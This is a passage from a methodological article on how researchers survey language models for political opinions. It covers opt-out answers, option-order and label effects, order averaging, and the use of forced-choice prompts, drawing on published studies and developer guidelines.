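It is less clear where the displaced answers go. One theory from survey research, opinion floating, is that people without an opinion choose the middle option when they can't say "don't know". Some of the smaller models showed a weak tendency to do this, but no model did so consistently. Tjuatja and colleagues instead added "don't know" to scales that had a middle option. The original Llama 2 models then chose the middle 2 to 4 points less often, as the theory predicts, but GPT-3.5 Turbo chose it 12 points more often. The theory is also uncertain for people, since the British respondents kept choosing "neither/nor" when "don't know" was offered.

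Models do not always use an option that lets them avoid choosing a side. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked eight models which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants, and the models could choose to flip a coin. People chose the coin flip in most kinds of case, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, though still much less than people. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" somewhat changed the answers from Claude and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the models still rarely declined to choose a patient.

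Two of these models were also asked the World Values Survey questions. Llama 3.3 70B never chose "don't know" there, which is consistent with its answers to the kidney questions, while Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it 11.0% of the time. The difference between the two studies may come from their subjects, since developers often train models to be careful about elections and have less reason to do so for a choice between two imaginary patients. Another possible reason is that choosing a coin flip is still a way of deciding, unlike answering "don't know".

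The kidney prompts kept the earlier cases in the conversation, and this may have lowered the figures slightly. When each case came in a fresh prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the coin flip every time in two cases where the patients differed only in how much they drank.

Even frequent use of an opt-out may not reflect real uncertainty. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by people who could flip the coin instead of choosing a patient. The models learned to flip it, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient.

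"Don't know" is also a poor label for a chatbot's refusal, because it suggests a lack of knowledge when the model may be following a rule against giving political opinions. Offering both "I have no opinion" and "I prefer not to say" separates having no view from declining to give one, although a model may not choose between them reliably.

### Letters or numbers

Numbers suit a rating scale because they show its order, but they also suggest amounts, so a model may take 5 to mean "more" where it means "not important". A scoring program that reads only the first character of a reply cannot tell 1 from 10. The World Values Survey prompts labelled "don't know" as −1, so a program that averaged the labels without removing −1 would count "don't know" as an opinion beyond the end of the scale.

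Letters avoid these problems and are safer for Pew's question, whose options are phrases rather than amounts. The results for "allow" and "forbid" suggest that letters do not prevent label effects. Neither study compared letters with numbers on the same questions.

### The abortion question in three formats

The first version has two options:

```
Do you think abortion should be:

A. Legal in all or most cases
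B. Illegal in all or most cases

Answer only with the label.
```

The second has five points and a middle position:

```
Do you think abortion should be:

A. Legal in all cases
B. Legal in most cases
C. Legal in about half of cases
D. Illegal in most cases
E. Illegal in all cases

Answer only with the label.
```

The third keeps Pew's four options and adds two opt-outs:

```
Do you think abortion should be:

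A. Legal in all cases
B. Legal in most cases
C. Illegal in most cases
D. Illegal in all cases
E. I have no opinion on this
F. I prefer not to say

Answer only with the label.
```

Suppose that a respondent, human or model, picks the nearest option available. The table shows what the researcher would record.

| Respondent's position | Two options | Five points | Four points and opt-outs |
|---|---|---|---|
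| Legal in all cases | A, the same as "most" | A | A |
| Legal in most cases | A, the same as "all" | B | B |
| Legal in about half | A or B | C | B or C, or E by mistake |
| No opinion | A or B, as a guess | Any letter, perhaps often C | E |
| Has an opinion but won't give it | A or B, or no valid label | Any letter, or no valid label | F |

Combining the second and third versions would give every row its own answer, but the list would have seven options and no longer match Pew's. A researcher who wants to compare the model with the public can ask Pew's original question and run the longer version separately. If the model answers B to Pew's question and "I prefer not to say" to the longer version, its choice of B depended on not having that option, and the researcher should report both answers.

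None of the three versions can record the view that abortion should be legal early in pregnancy and illegal later. Adding that view as a compromise option would capture it but also draw answers away from the other options, and how many would depend on the wording. Separate questions about each stage of pregnancy would record it without changing Pew's list.

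## Ordering the options and separating position from content

In the abortion prompt, "Legal in all cases" comes first and has the letter A. A model may pick it because of its content, its position or its letter, and a single reply cannot show which. To find out, a researcher has to ask the question again with the options rearranged.

### Position effects and label effects

A position effect is a change in the chosen answer caused by the order of the options. Survey researchers call a bias towards early options primacy and a bias towards late ones recency. A label effect is a change in the chosen answer caused by the letters or numbers attached to the options.

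A preference for a letter is easy to confuse with a preference for a position because the letters normally appear in order. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system that chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times on 50 multiple-choice questions, although the correct answers were probably spread about evenly. The system may have favoured the letter D or the final position. Its developers asked each question again with the answer texts moved and the letters left in place, then took a majority vote. This reduces the error from either preference but cannot show which one the system had, because D still came last every time.

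To separate them, the researcher also has to move the letters. The two-option abortion question then has four versions.

| First line | Second line | A model that always picks the first line | A model that always picks A | A model that favours legal abortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Legal | B. Illegal | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| A. Illegal | B. Legal | Illegal | Illegal | Legal |
| B. Legal | A. Illegal | Legal | Illegal | Legal |
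| B. Illegal | A. Legal | Illegal | Legal | Legal |

Most studies use only the top two versions, in which the first option is always labeled A. These are enough to cancel the effects of position and label, since each answer comes first and is labeled A once. But they can't distinguish a model that always picks the first option from one that always picks A, so a researcher who wants to separate the two effects also needs the other two versions.

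### How large order effects are in people

Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, analysed an experiment in the 1984 General Social Survey. Respondents saw a card listing 13 qualities a child might have and named the three most desirable. About two-thirds saw the usual order and the rest saw it reversed. The share choosing "honest" fell from 65.7% when it was third on the card to 48.4% when it was third from the end. The share choosing "good manners" fell from 26.4% when it was listed first to 10.1% when it was listed last, and its popularity rank fell from fifth to eleventh. The shares changed little for qualities near the middle of the card, whose positions were similar in both orders.

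Krosnick and Alwin attribute this primacy effect to how people read. Early options get more thought and set a standard for the later ones, and some people stop at the first answer that seems acceptable. As the theory predicts, the effect was stronger among people with less education and smaller vocabularies. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, the theory predicts a recency effect instead, because listeners have the most time to think about the last option.

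Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007) combined 548 experiments on two-option questions from Gallup telephone polls in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*. An answer gained 2.19 percentage points on average when interviewers read it last. Recency (favoring the last answer) was statistically significant in 19.2% of the experiments, and primacy (favoring the first) in 1.8%.

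### What causes the effects in models

A model has access to the whole list when it answers, so explanations of order effects based on human patience and memory do not carry over easily. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) attributed models' sensitivity to option order mainly to the labels. The models assigned some letters more probability than others, independent of the options' content, while position effects were less regular and varied with the model and the task. Their correction estimates the model's preference for each letter and removes it from the answer probabilities.

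*When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) disputes the claim that option letters cause more of the bias than option position. It repeated the experiment that seemed to rule out position as a cause and got results that varied too much between models to support a conclusion. Replacing the letters with rare symbols changed the bias unpredictably but did not remove it.

*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) mentions that a preference for a letter could come from ordinary text, where "A" may be more common than "D". *Anchored Answers* (2024) traced the preference in GPT-2, a 2019 model, to a few attention heads, the components that control which earlier pieces of text influence the next one. In one example, one of these heads gave more weight to the letter A than to the letter of the correct answer.

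Later training may add to the problem. Developers often train chatbots with reward models, which are programs that score the chatbot's replies. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some reward models score multiple-choice answers differently depending on the correct answer's position. The standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the four positions ranged from under 1 percentage point to almost 28. A chatbot could learn a position preference from such scores, but the tests did not cover chatbots trained with these reward models.

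### A census questionnaire for 43 models

The most influential test of order effects in surveys of models used questions with no political content. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) took 25 questions on subjects such as sex, health insurance, schooling and income from the American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau, and put them to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They recorded the probability each model gave to each answer letter as the first token of its reply, rather than collecting written replies. They then rescaled these probabilities to add up to one.

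They then asked each question with its answers in every possible order, keeping the letters in alphabetical order. For a question with *k* answers, a model that responds only to content will pick A in a share 1/*k* of cases overall, because each answer spends the same time beside the A. Their measure of the preference for A is the difference:

A-bias = P(model picks A, over all orders) − 1/*k*

On a four-option question, a model that always picks A has an A-bias score of 0.75, and an unbiased model scores 0. All 43 models showed a substantial A-bias. Models with up to a few billion parameters often gave the same letter almost every time, and training models to be assistants did not reduce the bias much. The models still preferred A when the option labelled A moved to other places in the list, so at least part of the bias came from the label rather than the position.

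To remove these effects, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues calculated an "adjusted response", the probability of each answer, such as "female", averaged over all orders of the answers. For questions with more than six answers they used at most 5,000 orders, and for OpenAI's models at most 50, to limit the cost.

They measured how evenly a model spread its answers with normalised entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_k log p_k) / log *k*

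Here p₁ to p_k are the probabilities of the *k* answers. H is 1 when all answers are equally likely and 0 when one answer has all the probability. Among people, H varies a lot between questions. When asked their sex, people split almost evenly, while most answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year.

Before adjustment, larger models had higher entropy, which could have been mistaken for greater diversity of opinion. After adjustment, the difference disappeared. Models without assistant training had an entropy of about 1 on every question, whatever their size. The entropy of assistant models varied more from question to question, but their answers were still more evenly spread than the census figures, and the variation did not consistently bring them closer to those figures. GPT-4 came closest to the American population, but its adjusted response was nearer to the census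 figures than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

A model has no sex, income or health insurance, so an even split is arguably about as good an answer as it can give to the census questions. That limits what those questions show about opinions. But the finding most relevant to opinion research also held for opinion polls, including the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used.

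### Why models seemed to resemble the groups that answer most evenly

Researchers often compare a model's answers with those of different groups and report which group it resembles most. If the model's answers are close to an even split, the comparison mostly measures how evenly each group is split. In an invented example, a model's answers are 50% for a policy and 50% against, one group's are 55 to 45, and another's are 80 to 20. The model is closer to the first group, but it would be just as close if that group were at 45 to 55, so the resemblance does not show whether the model leans for or against the policy.

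Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the more evenly a group's answers were spread across the options, the more the models appeared to represent that group. This held for the census questions, about 1,500 Pew questions with 60 American groups, and about 2,300 questions from international surveys with 60 national populations. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that models without assistant training were most like people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics, and least like widowed people and those over 65. The groups these models most resembled answer most evenly within their categories of income, ideology and religion, while widowed people and those over 65 answer least evenly within theirs, marital status and age.

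This gives a simpler explanation for which group a model resembles, though it does not prove that training data has no influence. A researcher has to rule out that explanation by including an imaginary respondent who splits evenly on every question. If the groups rank in the same order for that respondent as for the model, the ranking is weak evidence about the model.

### What newer models do

The average order effect has become small in some recent tests. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compared 21 runs of each item in one order with 12 in the reverse order. Options gained only 2.1 percentage points on average from coming first, about the size of the effect in Gallup's telephone polls. In 82.7% of the combinations of model and item, all 33 runs gave the same answer. But GPT-5 mini showed order effects of up to 23.3 points in the yes/no format, so individual models can have large order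 effects even when the average is small.

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 moral dilemmas, with 1.35 million trials. In a yes/no question, a model may favour an option because of its position or because of the word "yes" or "no". Huang separated these effects by switching "approve" with "oppose" and reversing the printed options, and measured each on a scale where 1 is the largest possible pull. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the last option. Where position pulls were sizeable, Claude models favoured the last option and Gemini models the first, but different labels could reverse the direction. A researcher therefore can't measure a "Claude effect" in one format and subtract it from results in another.

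Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no preference for the word "yes" or "no", but it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, whether that was approving of an action or opposing it. It did so even when neutral letters replaced the two words. The size of this tendency was 0.42. Reordering the options cannot remove it, because the affirmative answer stays affirmative wherever it appears in the list. The remedy is to pair each statement with its negation, as in a test for acquiescence.

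Reasoning weakened many of the effects but did not remove them all. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning cut the position pull from 0.13 to 0.02, but the pull towards a word remained. A model may also write no reasoning even when reasoning is enabled, as Sonnet 4.6 did on 96.5% of calls at the low setting.

Downloadable models are often less stable. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) had three of them, from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Ministral 3 families, play real adults in Chile, France and Brazil and choose between pairs of policy proposals labelled A and B. Swapping the two proposals changed between 12.3% and 31.2% of the choices. In France and Brazil, Gemma and Qwen leaned towards A, and Ministral towards B.

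The French and Brazilian data also show how an order effect can be mistaken for accuracy. The files listed the proposal each respondent had chosen first, so a model that tended to pick option A would match respondents well even if it used no information about them. When the researchers added words to the ends of the left-right scale in the prompt, Qwen's agreement with the French respondents rose by 12.1 points in the original order but fell by 6.0 points in the reversed order. A study that used only the original order would have reported a large improvement.

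The order of the options also affects answers on rating scales. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) asked Phi-3, a small model from 2024, to answer 193 World Values Survey questions as a member of various groups, and reversed the answer scale for half of the replies. After they converted the answers back to one direction, the averages for the two orders differed by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or most of a step on a five-point scale. The model favoured later options. Rupprecht and colleagues found this recency bias in all nine models they tested with questions from the same survey.

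By contrast, Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, found that models without assistant training tended to choose options listed earlier. They put 1,235 opinion questions to eight downloadable models, each before and after that training, with the options in six orders. The training cut the variation between answers by about half. Removing the option labels made the assistant versions' answers more consistent across orders, but a reply then has to repeat an option's text, which is harder for a program to read.

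### HardChoices: both orders on 19 issues

Nikolaev (2026), in *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, built a questionnaire on 19 issues that divide people within the same political camp, such as whether to legalise sex work or keep nuclear power stations. Each item pairs two opposed statements, and the model answers on a five-point scale that runs from support for one to support for the other. The model can declare indifference but can't support both statements, as it could if it were asked about each one separately.

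The model answers each item in both orders, and the two answers together lead to one of three results:

- a stance, if the model supports the same side both times
- indifference, if it takes the midpoint
- inconsistency, if its side changes with the order

Large and small models were seldom indifferent and often inconsistent. When they took a stance, it was mostly the same one. They also weakly preferred the second statement.

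Counting inconsistent answers separately has an advantage over averaging them. If a model supports legal sex work when the options are in one order and opposes it when they are reversed, the average is the midpoint, and the researcher might report a moderate position that the model never took. But a contradiction between two single answers does not prove a position effect, because a model that picked a side at random would contradict itself half the time. Researchers can distinguish a position effect from random choice only by running each order repeatedly.

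### The arithmetic of order averaging

Order averaging means asking the same question with the options in several orders and averaging the results. Suppose a model picks "legal" in 80% of runs when that option comes first and 40% when it comes second. The average is (80 + 40) / 2 = 60%.

The plain average treats a change from 50% to 60% like a change from 89% to 99%, although the second takes a much stronger push. Log-odds allow for this. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below. Assume that the content of an answer adds a fixed amount *c* to the log-odds of "legal" in both orders, and that first place adds an amount *b* while second place subtracts it. Then:

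- legal first: *c* + *b* = ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39
- legal second: *c* − *b* = ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.41

Half the sum gives the content part, *c* = 0.49, and half the difference gives the position part, *b* = 0.90. Converted back to a percentage, the content part is 62%, the share that would pick "legal" if position had no influence. This is close to the plain average, so the choice of method matters little here.

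The position part is nearly twice as large as the content part, and whenever the position part is larger, the majority answer changes with the order of the options. This model leans towards "legal", but a researcher who asked in only one order could have reported either strong support for legal abortion or a majority against it.

The next table keeps the position part at 0.90 and changes only the content part.

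| Content part | Legal first | Legal second | Gap | Plain average | Content alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 29% | 42 points | 50% | 50% |
| 0.49 | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 60% | 62% |
| 3 | 98% | 89% | 9 points | 94% | 95% |

The same push moves the answer by 42 points when the model has no preference and by 9 when it has a strong one. A small gap on questions where the model has a strong preference therefore doesn't show that it resists position effects. Huang found this pattern in real models, where the effects were largest on dilemmas the model rated as nearly balanced. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was steady even on those. Gemini 3 Flash looked equally steady overall, but only three of its dilemmas were near a tie, and the statistical model fitted to its answers suggested large pulls in opposite directions.

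Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%. A common fix is to add half a reply to each side of the count, so that 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21.

### When averaging hides the lack of a preference

Averaging across both orders recovers a preference when content has some influence in each. In the worked example, the average for "legal" was higher than position alone would predict. If a model ignores the content and always picks A, each of the two options averages exactly 50%, the same result a model with evenly balanced views would produce.

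Won, Jang and Kim (2026) found in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* that averaging over both option orders can hide a model's preference for a position. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean, 20 times in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 40 runs, so it chose each side 50% of the time. Claude Fable 5 chose the same side in 93% of runs, changing its letter when the options moved.

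DeepSeek V4 Flash's most frequent letter was the same in both orders on all 18 dilemmas, and Opus 4.8's was the same on 11. A model that chose either letter with equal probability in every run would match on about 34% of dilemmas, or 6 of the 18. Claude Sonnet 5 matched on 9, which is not clearly more than chance.

A model that picks the same letter in both orders may have no preference between the options and simply default to that letter. *Utility Engineering* (2025) takes this view. GPT-4o picked A in both orders when choosing between receiving $3,000 and a car, and the paper treats the resulting 50% for each option as a correct record of indifference. In support, it found that a formula giving each outcome a fixed value predicted the models' choices much better after averaging over both orders.

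The results of Won and colleagues suggest that this explanation does not fit every case. With reasoning switched on, the share of matching letters fell from 100% to 22% for DeepSeek and from 61% to 22% for Opus. Their index of commitment is 0 when every average is 50% and 1 when the model always takes the same side. It rose from 0.06 to 0.63 for DeepSeek and from 0.34 to 0.64 for Opus, though nearly all of Opus's rise came from replacing Anthropic's subscription software with direct access to the model, before reasoning was switched on. The models could evidently tell the options apart, but the first set-up did not show it. Won and colleagues claim only that the earlier figures could not be read as neutrality, not that the later ones are the models' true values.

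A researcher who finds an average of 50% should therefore look at the two orders separately. If both are near 50%, the model's choice varies between runs. If one is near 100% and the other near 0%, position or label determined the answer, and the result is not evidence of a balanced view. Rerunning the question with reasoning allowed can show whether a preference appears. The researcher can also add a neutral option. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offered 24 models the answers "equal preference" and "depends", and between 48.2% and 100% of their stated preferences became neutral. A model that answers "depends" can still have a clear preference in each specific case, so not all of these replies mean indifference.

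### A procedure for two, four and more options

With two options:

1. Ask in both orders, equally often and in fresh prompts. With 50 runs per order, chance alone can produce a gap of about 20 points between the orders. With 200 runs, it can produce about 10.
2. Report the percentage for each order as well as the average, and calculate the content and position parts.
3. If the majority answer changes with the order, record the item as inconsistent. Across a set of items, report how many there are.
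4. To find out whether position or label is responsible, add the two versions with the letters swapped.

With four options, the right orders depend on whether the options form a scale. If they do not, the four rotations (1234, 2341, 3412, 4123) put each option in each position once, without using all 24 possible orders. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses all four rotations. Rotation keeps the same options next to each other. The orders 1243, 2314, 3421 and 4132 avoid this because each option follows every other option exactly once.

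Pew's four answers form a scale, and rotating them would break its order by placing "illegal in all cases" directly before "legal in all cases". Asking the question forwards and backwards, as Pew does with its respondents, keeps the scale intact. This balances the "legal" side against the "illegal" side, but the extreme answers still always come first or last and the moderate ones in the middle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model ignores the content and picks the first place 40% of the time, the second 20%, the third 10% and the fourth 30%. Averaging the two directions gives 35% for each extreme answer and 15% for each moderate one. Each side correctly totals 50%, but the model looks polarised. Running the rotations as well, as a check, would give an average of 25% for every answer and show that the apparent polarisation comes from position.

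Five options have 120 possible orders and six have 720, so testing every order soon becomes impractical. For options without a natural order, researchers can shuffle the list, use every rotation of the shuffled list, and repeat with new shuffles as the budget allows. For scales, they can use both directions. They can keep an opt-out option last throughout, then run one version with it first to see how much its position matters. Kreutner and colleagues' software can reverse or shuffle the options automatically and change the style of the labels.

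With any number of options, counting how often the model picked each position and each label can show whether something other than content affected its answers. If the model chose on content alone, a full set of rotations would give every position an equal share, so a count like 8, 8, 12 and 22 suggests a position effect. The same check would catch a model that always picks the first option. According to *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), picking the first option every time is enough to produce a clearly authoritarian score on the Political Compass Test.

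## Telling the model that it must choose

Reordering the options helps only if the model picks one. Many assistants summarise both sides or say they have no opinion when shown Pew's four answers on abortion without the line "Answer only with the label". Most researchers therefore tell the model that it must choose. Some of them think this uncovers a leaning that the model's training hides, while critics think it produces an answer the model would not otherwise give.

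### What developers want their assistants to do

OpenAI (2025) publishes the rules for its models in the Model Spec. In the October 27 version, it tells the assistant to answer moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, by describing the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". Violations of fundamental human rights are an exception, so the assistant should state clearly that slavery is wrong. If a user asks the assistant whether it believes in affirmative action, it may reply that it has no opinion but can present different perspectives.

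OpenAI says its assistant should not avoid a topic just because it is controversial, since it regards refusing to discuss a polarising topic as "itself a form of agenda". A model that follows this rule but also stays neutral would answer Pew's question by describing the arguments on each side without choosing one. A user would learn something from that response, but a researcher would have to count it as a non-answer.

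OpenAI also gives an example in which a user claims that they will be punished unless the assistant picks a side in a debate. The approved reply is "I'm flipping an imaginary coin and landing on: YES". A program that looked only for "yes" or "no" would record this as a stance, although the reply describes the choice as random.

A model that writes that it is choosing at random can only sample from its own probabilities. If the two answers were equally likely, a model asked 100 times whether abortion should be legal would answer yes about 50 times. If it answered yes 95 times, the choice was not an even draw, though the cause could be the order of the options or a preference for the word "yes" rather than a position on abortion.

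OpenAI wants a direct answer where it sees no moral ambiguity. In one of its examples, a user asks whether misgendering one person would be acceptable if it prevented a nuclear war, and allows only "yes" or "no". The approved reply is "Yes", and calling the question complex breaks the rules. A model's willingness to choose should therefore vary between questions in the same questionnaire. The Political Compass Test covers abortion, but also whether astrology "accurately explains many things", which a model can reject on the evidence.

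OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to these rules in the December 2025 and August 2026 updates, though both included small edits that the notes do not itemise.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the equivalent document for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to lean towards balanced information on political questions and generally to avoid "unsolicited political opinions", as most professionals who deal with the public do. Claude should also make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. A survey question does solicit an opinion, so this wording does not settle how Claude should respond. The comparison with professionals suggests that it should decline, as a librarian probably would if a visitor asked what the abortion law should be.

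Both companies treat neutrality as a default that their business customers can change. Under OpenAI's rules, a developer can tell the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model should then argue against it.

### How the rules reach the replies

Developers apply such rules partly through training. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* reports that Anthropic rewards Claude during training for answers the company considers neutral.

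Developers also use a system prompt, which is text that the model receives before the user's first message. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic rewrote Claude's system prompt to discourage unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric. The new prompt also includes an instruction to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a view so well that its supporters would accept the description as their own.

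How a researcher accesses the model can affect the test results. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) covers the system prompts for the Claude website and phone apps. Researchers who connect to the model directly through their own program normally work without those prompts and may get a different share of non-answers.

Models do not always follow their developer's rules. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering the whole Model Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Guo and Wolfe gave no separate figure for political opinions, and they used simple everyday requests rather than attempts to push the model.

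OpenAI tested its models for political bias with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. The models stayed close to neutral on mildly worded prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. One of the most common forms of bias was voicing a personal opinion. OpenAI's test therefore treats an opinion as a fault, while a forced-choice test needs one to produce a score.

### How early studies forced a choice

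*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) provides the basic evidence on forcing models to choose. It first reviews earlier work with the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements and offers no neutral answer. A search in February 2024 found 57 articles that mentioned both the political compass and language models. Twelve of these had used the test on a model, and ten of them had told the model to pick one of the four answers.

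The other two studies let the model reply freely and used a classifier to decide whether it agreed. One of them placed text-davinci-003, an early version of GPT-3.5, at about 0 on the economic scale and −4 on the social scale. A forced-choice study had placed nominally the same model at about −5 on both, well to the left. Forcing a choice may explain some of that gap, but the forced-choice study also scored replies differently and used the ChatGPT website, which may have been running another version.

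All twelve studies tested some version of GPT-3.5, and only five tested any other model. Eight did not report settings such as temperature. Only three varied the prompts or the order of the statements to see whether the result held. In one of those, GPT-3.5 scored much closer to the centre when the researchers negated the statements, which is what acquiescence would produce.

Baum and Villasenor of Brookings also forced a choice in *The Politics of AI* (2023). They told ChatGPT to consider only facts and to answer political statements with just "support" or "not support". Many of the answers leaned left. These answers are hard to interpret because facts alone cannot establish that something should be legal. To pick "support", the model has to add a value judgment, which the one-word reply does not show.

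### What ten models did without a forcing instruction

Röttger and colleagues then ran their own tests in January 2024, on ten models at a temperature of zero. They used no system prompt, so any reluctance to answer came from training. They showed each model the 62 statements and the four answers, but did not tell it to choose. They counted a reply as valid if the model picked exactly one answer.

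They then added four forcing instructions, one at a time. Two told the model to choose or to give only the label. The other two also claimed that someone would suffer if the model did not comply.

| Model | Valid answers without forcing | Response to forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, version 0.1 | 75.8% | 100% valid with every instruction |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.2 | 71.0% | Complied most with the mildest instruction |
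| Llama 2 13B | 45.2% | Complied with plain instructions, stopped when the prompt claimed harm |
| Llama 2 70B | Between 6.5% and 45.2% | Same as Llama 2 13B |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.5% | Same as Llama 2 13B |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 1.6% (one answer) | At least 80.6% valid |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 0% | At least 80.6% valid, more under pressure |
| Zephyr 7B | 0% | Complied most with the mildest instruction |
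| GPT-4, June 2023 | 0% | Few or no valid answers |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 0% | Few or no valid answers |

GPT-3.5, the model that all twelve earlier studies had tested, almost never chose an answer unless the prompt told it to. The left-leaning scores those studies reported for it therefore depended heavily on the forcing instruction. The instruction also determined which models could be scored. A ranking built on these prompts would have had to leave out GPT-4 or fill in its missing answers.

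Two of the researchers read 100 invalid replies, ten from each model, to see what the models wrote instead. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, usually noting that it was an AI. Only 6 gave no answer at all, which is what Röttger and colleagues meant by a refusal. In 63, the model argued for both sides of the statement, and in 22 for only one side. The remaining 9 did none of these.

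If 95 of the 100 replies contained a disclaimer and 22 argued for one side, at least 17 must have done both. In those replies, the model denied having an opinion and then argued for one. A program that looks for option labels would record these replies as non-answers, even though a reader would find a stance in each.

### Ten ways of asking the same thing

Forcing a model to choose would be less of a problem if the forced answers were stable. To test their stability, Röttger and colleagues wrote ten versions of the prompt's opening words, such as "What is your view on the following proposition" and "What are your thoughts on the following proposition". They used the two models that had complied most, Mistral 7B version 0.1 and the November version of GPT-3.5.

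GPT-3.5 and Mistral stayed on the left and libertarian side of the chart under every wording, but their positions varied. On scales from −10 to 10, GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 (economic) and −1.9 (social) with one wording and −3.2 and −4.4 with another. Mistral's scores changed from −3.6 and −5.2 to −6.0 and −3.5. Each shift is a distance of about 3 points on the chart, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own 2020 chart.

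Individual answers changed more than the totals did. Depending on the prompt's wording, Mistral switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 14 of the 62 statements, and GPT-3.5 did so on 23. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when it asked for its "view". One differing answer in ten is enough for a statement to be counted. Even so, a study that used a single wording could have reported either answer.

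### The same statements in free text

In the last experiment, Röttger and colleagues removed the four options. They used ten versions of the prompt again, this time asking the same two models to write or speak about each statement in an everyday setting, such as a personal blog, a podcast or a town hall meeting. GPT-4 then classified each text as agreeing with the statement, disagreeing with it or neither. Its labels matched the researchers' on 99% of sampled replies from Mistral and 100% of those from GPT-3.5.

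GPT-3.5's majority answer reversed on 19 of the 62 statements and Mistral's on 23. Every reversal went from agreeing in the multiple-choice format to disagreeing in free text. If free text had simply brought out different political views, some answers should have changed from disagreeing to agreeing.

The obvious explanation is acquiescence, meaning that the models agreed too readily when they only had to pick a label. The order of the options could also have inflated agreement, because the list ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and a model might favour later options. Röttger and colleagues did not reverse the list. The free-text prompts may have been biased towards disagreement, since a debate or an opinion piece can invite it. In the 200 texts the researchers labelled by hand, the models disagreed with the statement 79% of the time.

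Röttger and colleagues also report an ideological shift. On the economic scale, 66.6% of GPT-3.5's changes and 70.0% of Mistral's went from left to right. On the social scale, 84.6% and 69.2% went from authoritarian to libertarian. But the direction of a change depends on how the test words the statement. Changing from agree to disagree counts as a move to the right if agreeing was the left-wing answer, but as a move to the left on a statement like "The rich are too highly taxed". A general drop in agreement could therefore look like a shift in ideology. Adding a negated version of each statement would have helped to distinguish between them.

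The free-text prompts still told the models to take a clear stance by agreeing or disagreeing. The experiment therefore compares two formats in which the models were told to choose, and does not show what they would have written if they could stay neutral. The free-text answers were also not fully stable, as Mistral contradicted itself on 10 statements and GPT-3.5 on 13 across the ten versions.

### What newer models do

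All ten models are long out of date, and most current systems do not show GPT-4's near-total resistance to choosing. Nearly all the models in the Brookings and Barmettler tests picked an option when the prompt required one.

Google's Gemini was the exception in both tests, but not every Google model is as reluctant to answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rated political statements in a study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, though on a scale with a midpoint. Newer models do not always refuse less often than older ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the Brookings questions far more often than its predecessor.

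Refusing to choose a side is different from refusing to help with politics. In Anthropic's view, a model can treat a political side unfairly by refusing to engage with some arguments. In the company's own test of matching requests from opposite sides, Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness and seldom refused, according to Fortune. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. A model that argues equally well for both sides of the abortion debate can score high on this test and still pick "legal in most cases" every time a researcher forces a choice.

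Brookings and Barmettler required an answer from the start, so their results show that most newer models choose an option when told they must, but not how often those models would have chosen one without that instruction.

### Does forcing reveal a stance or create one?

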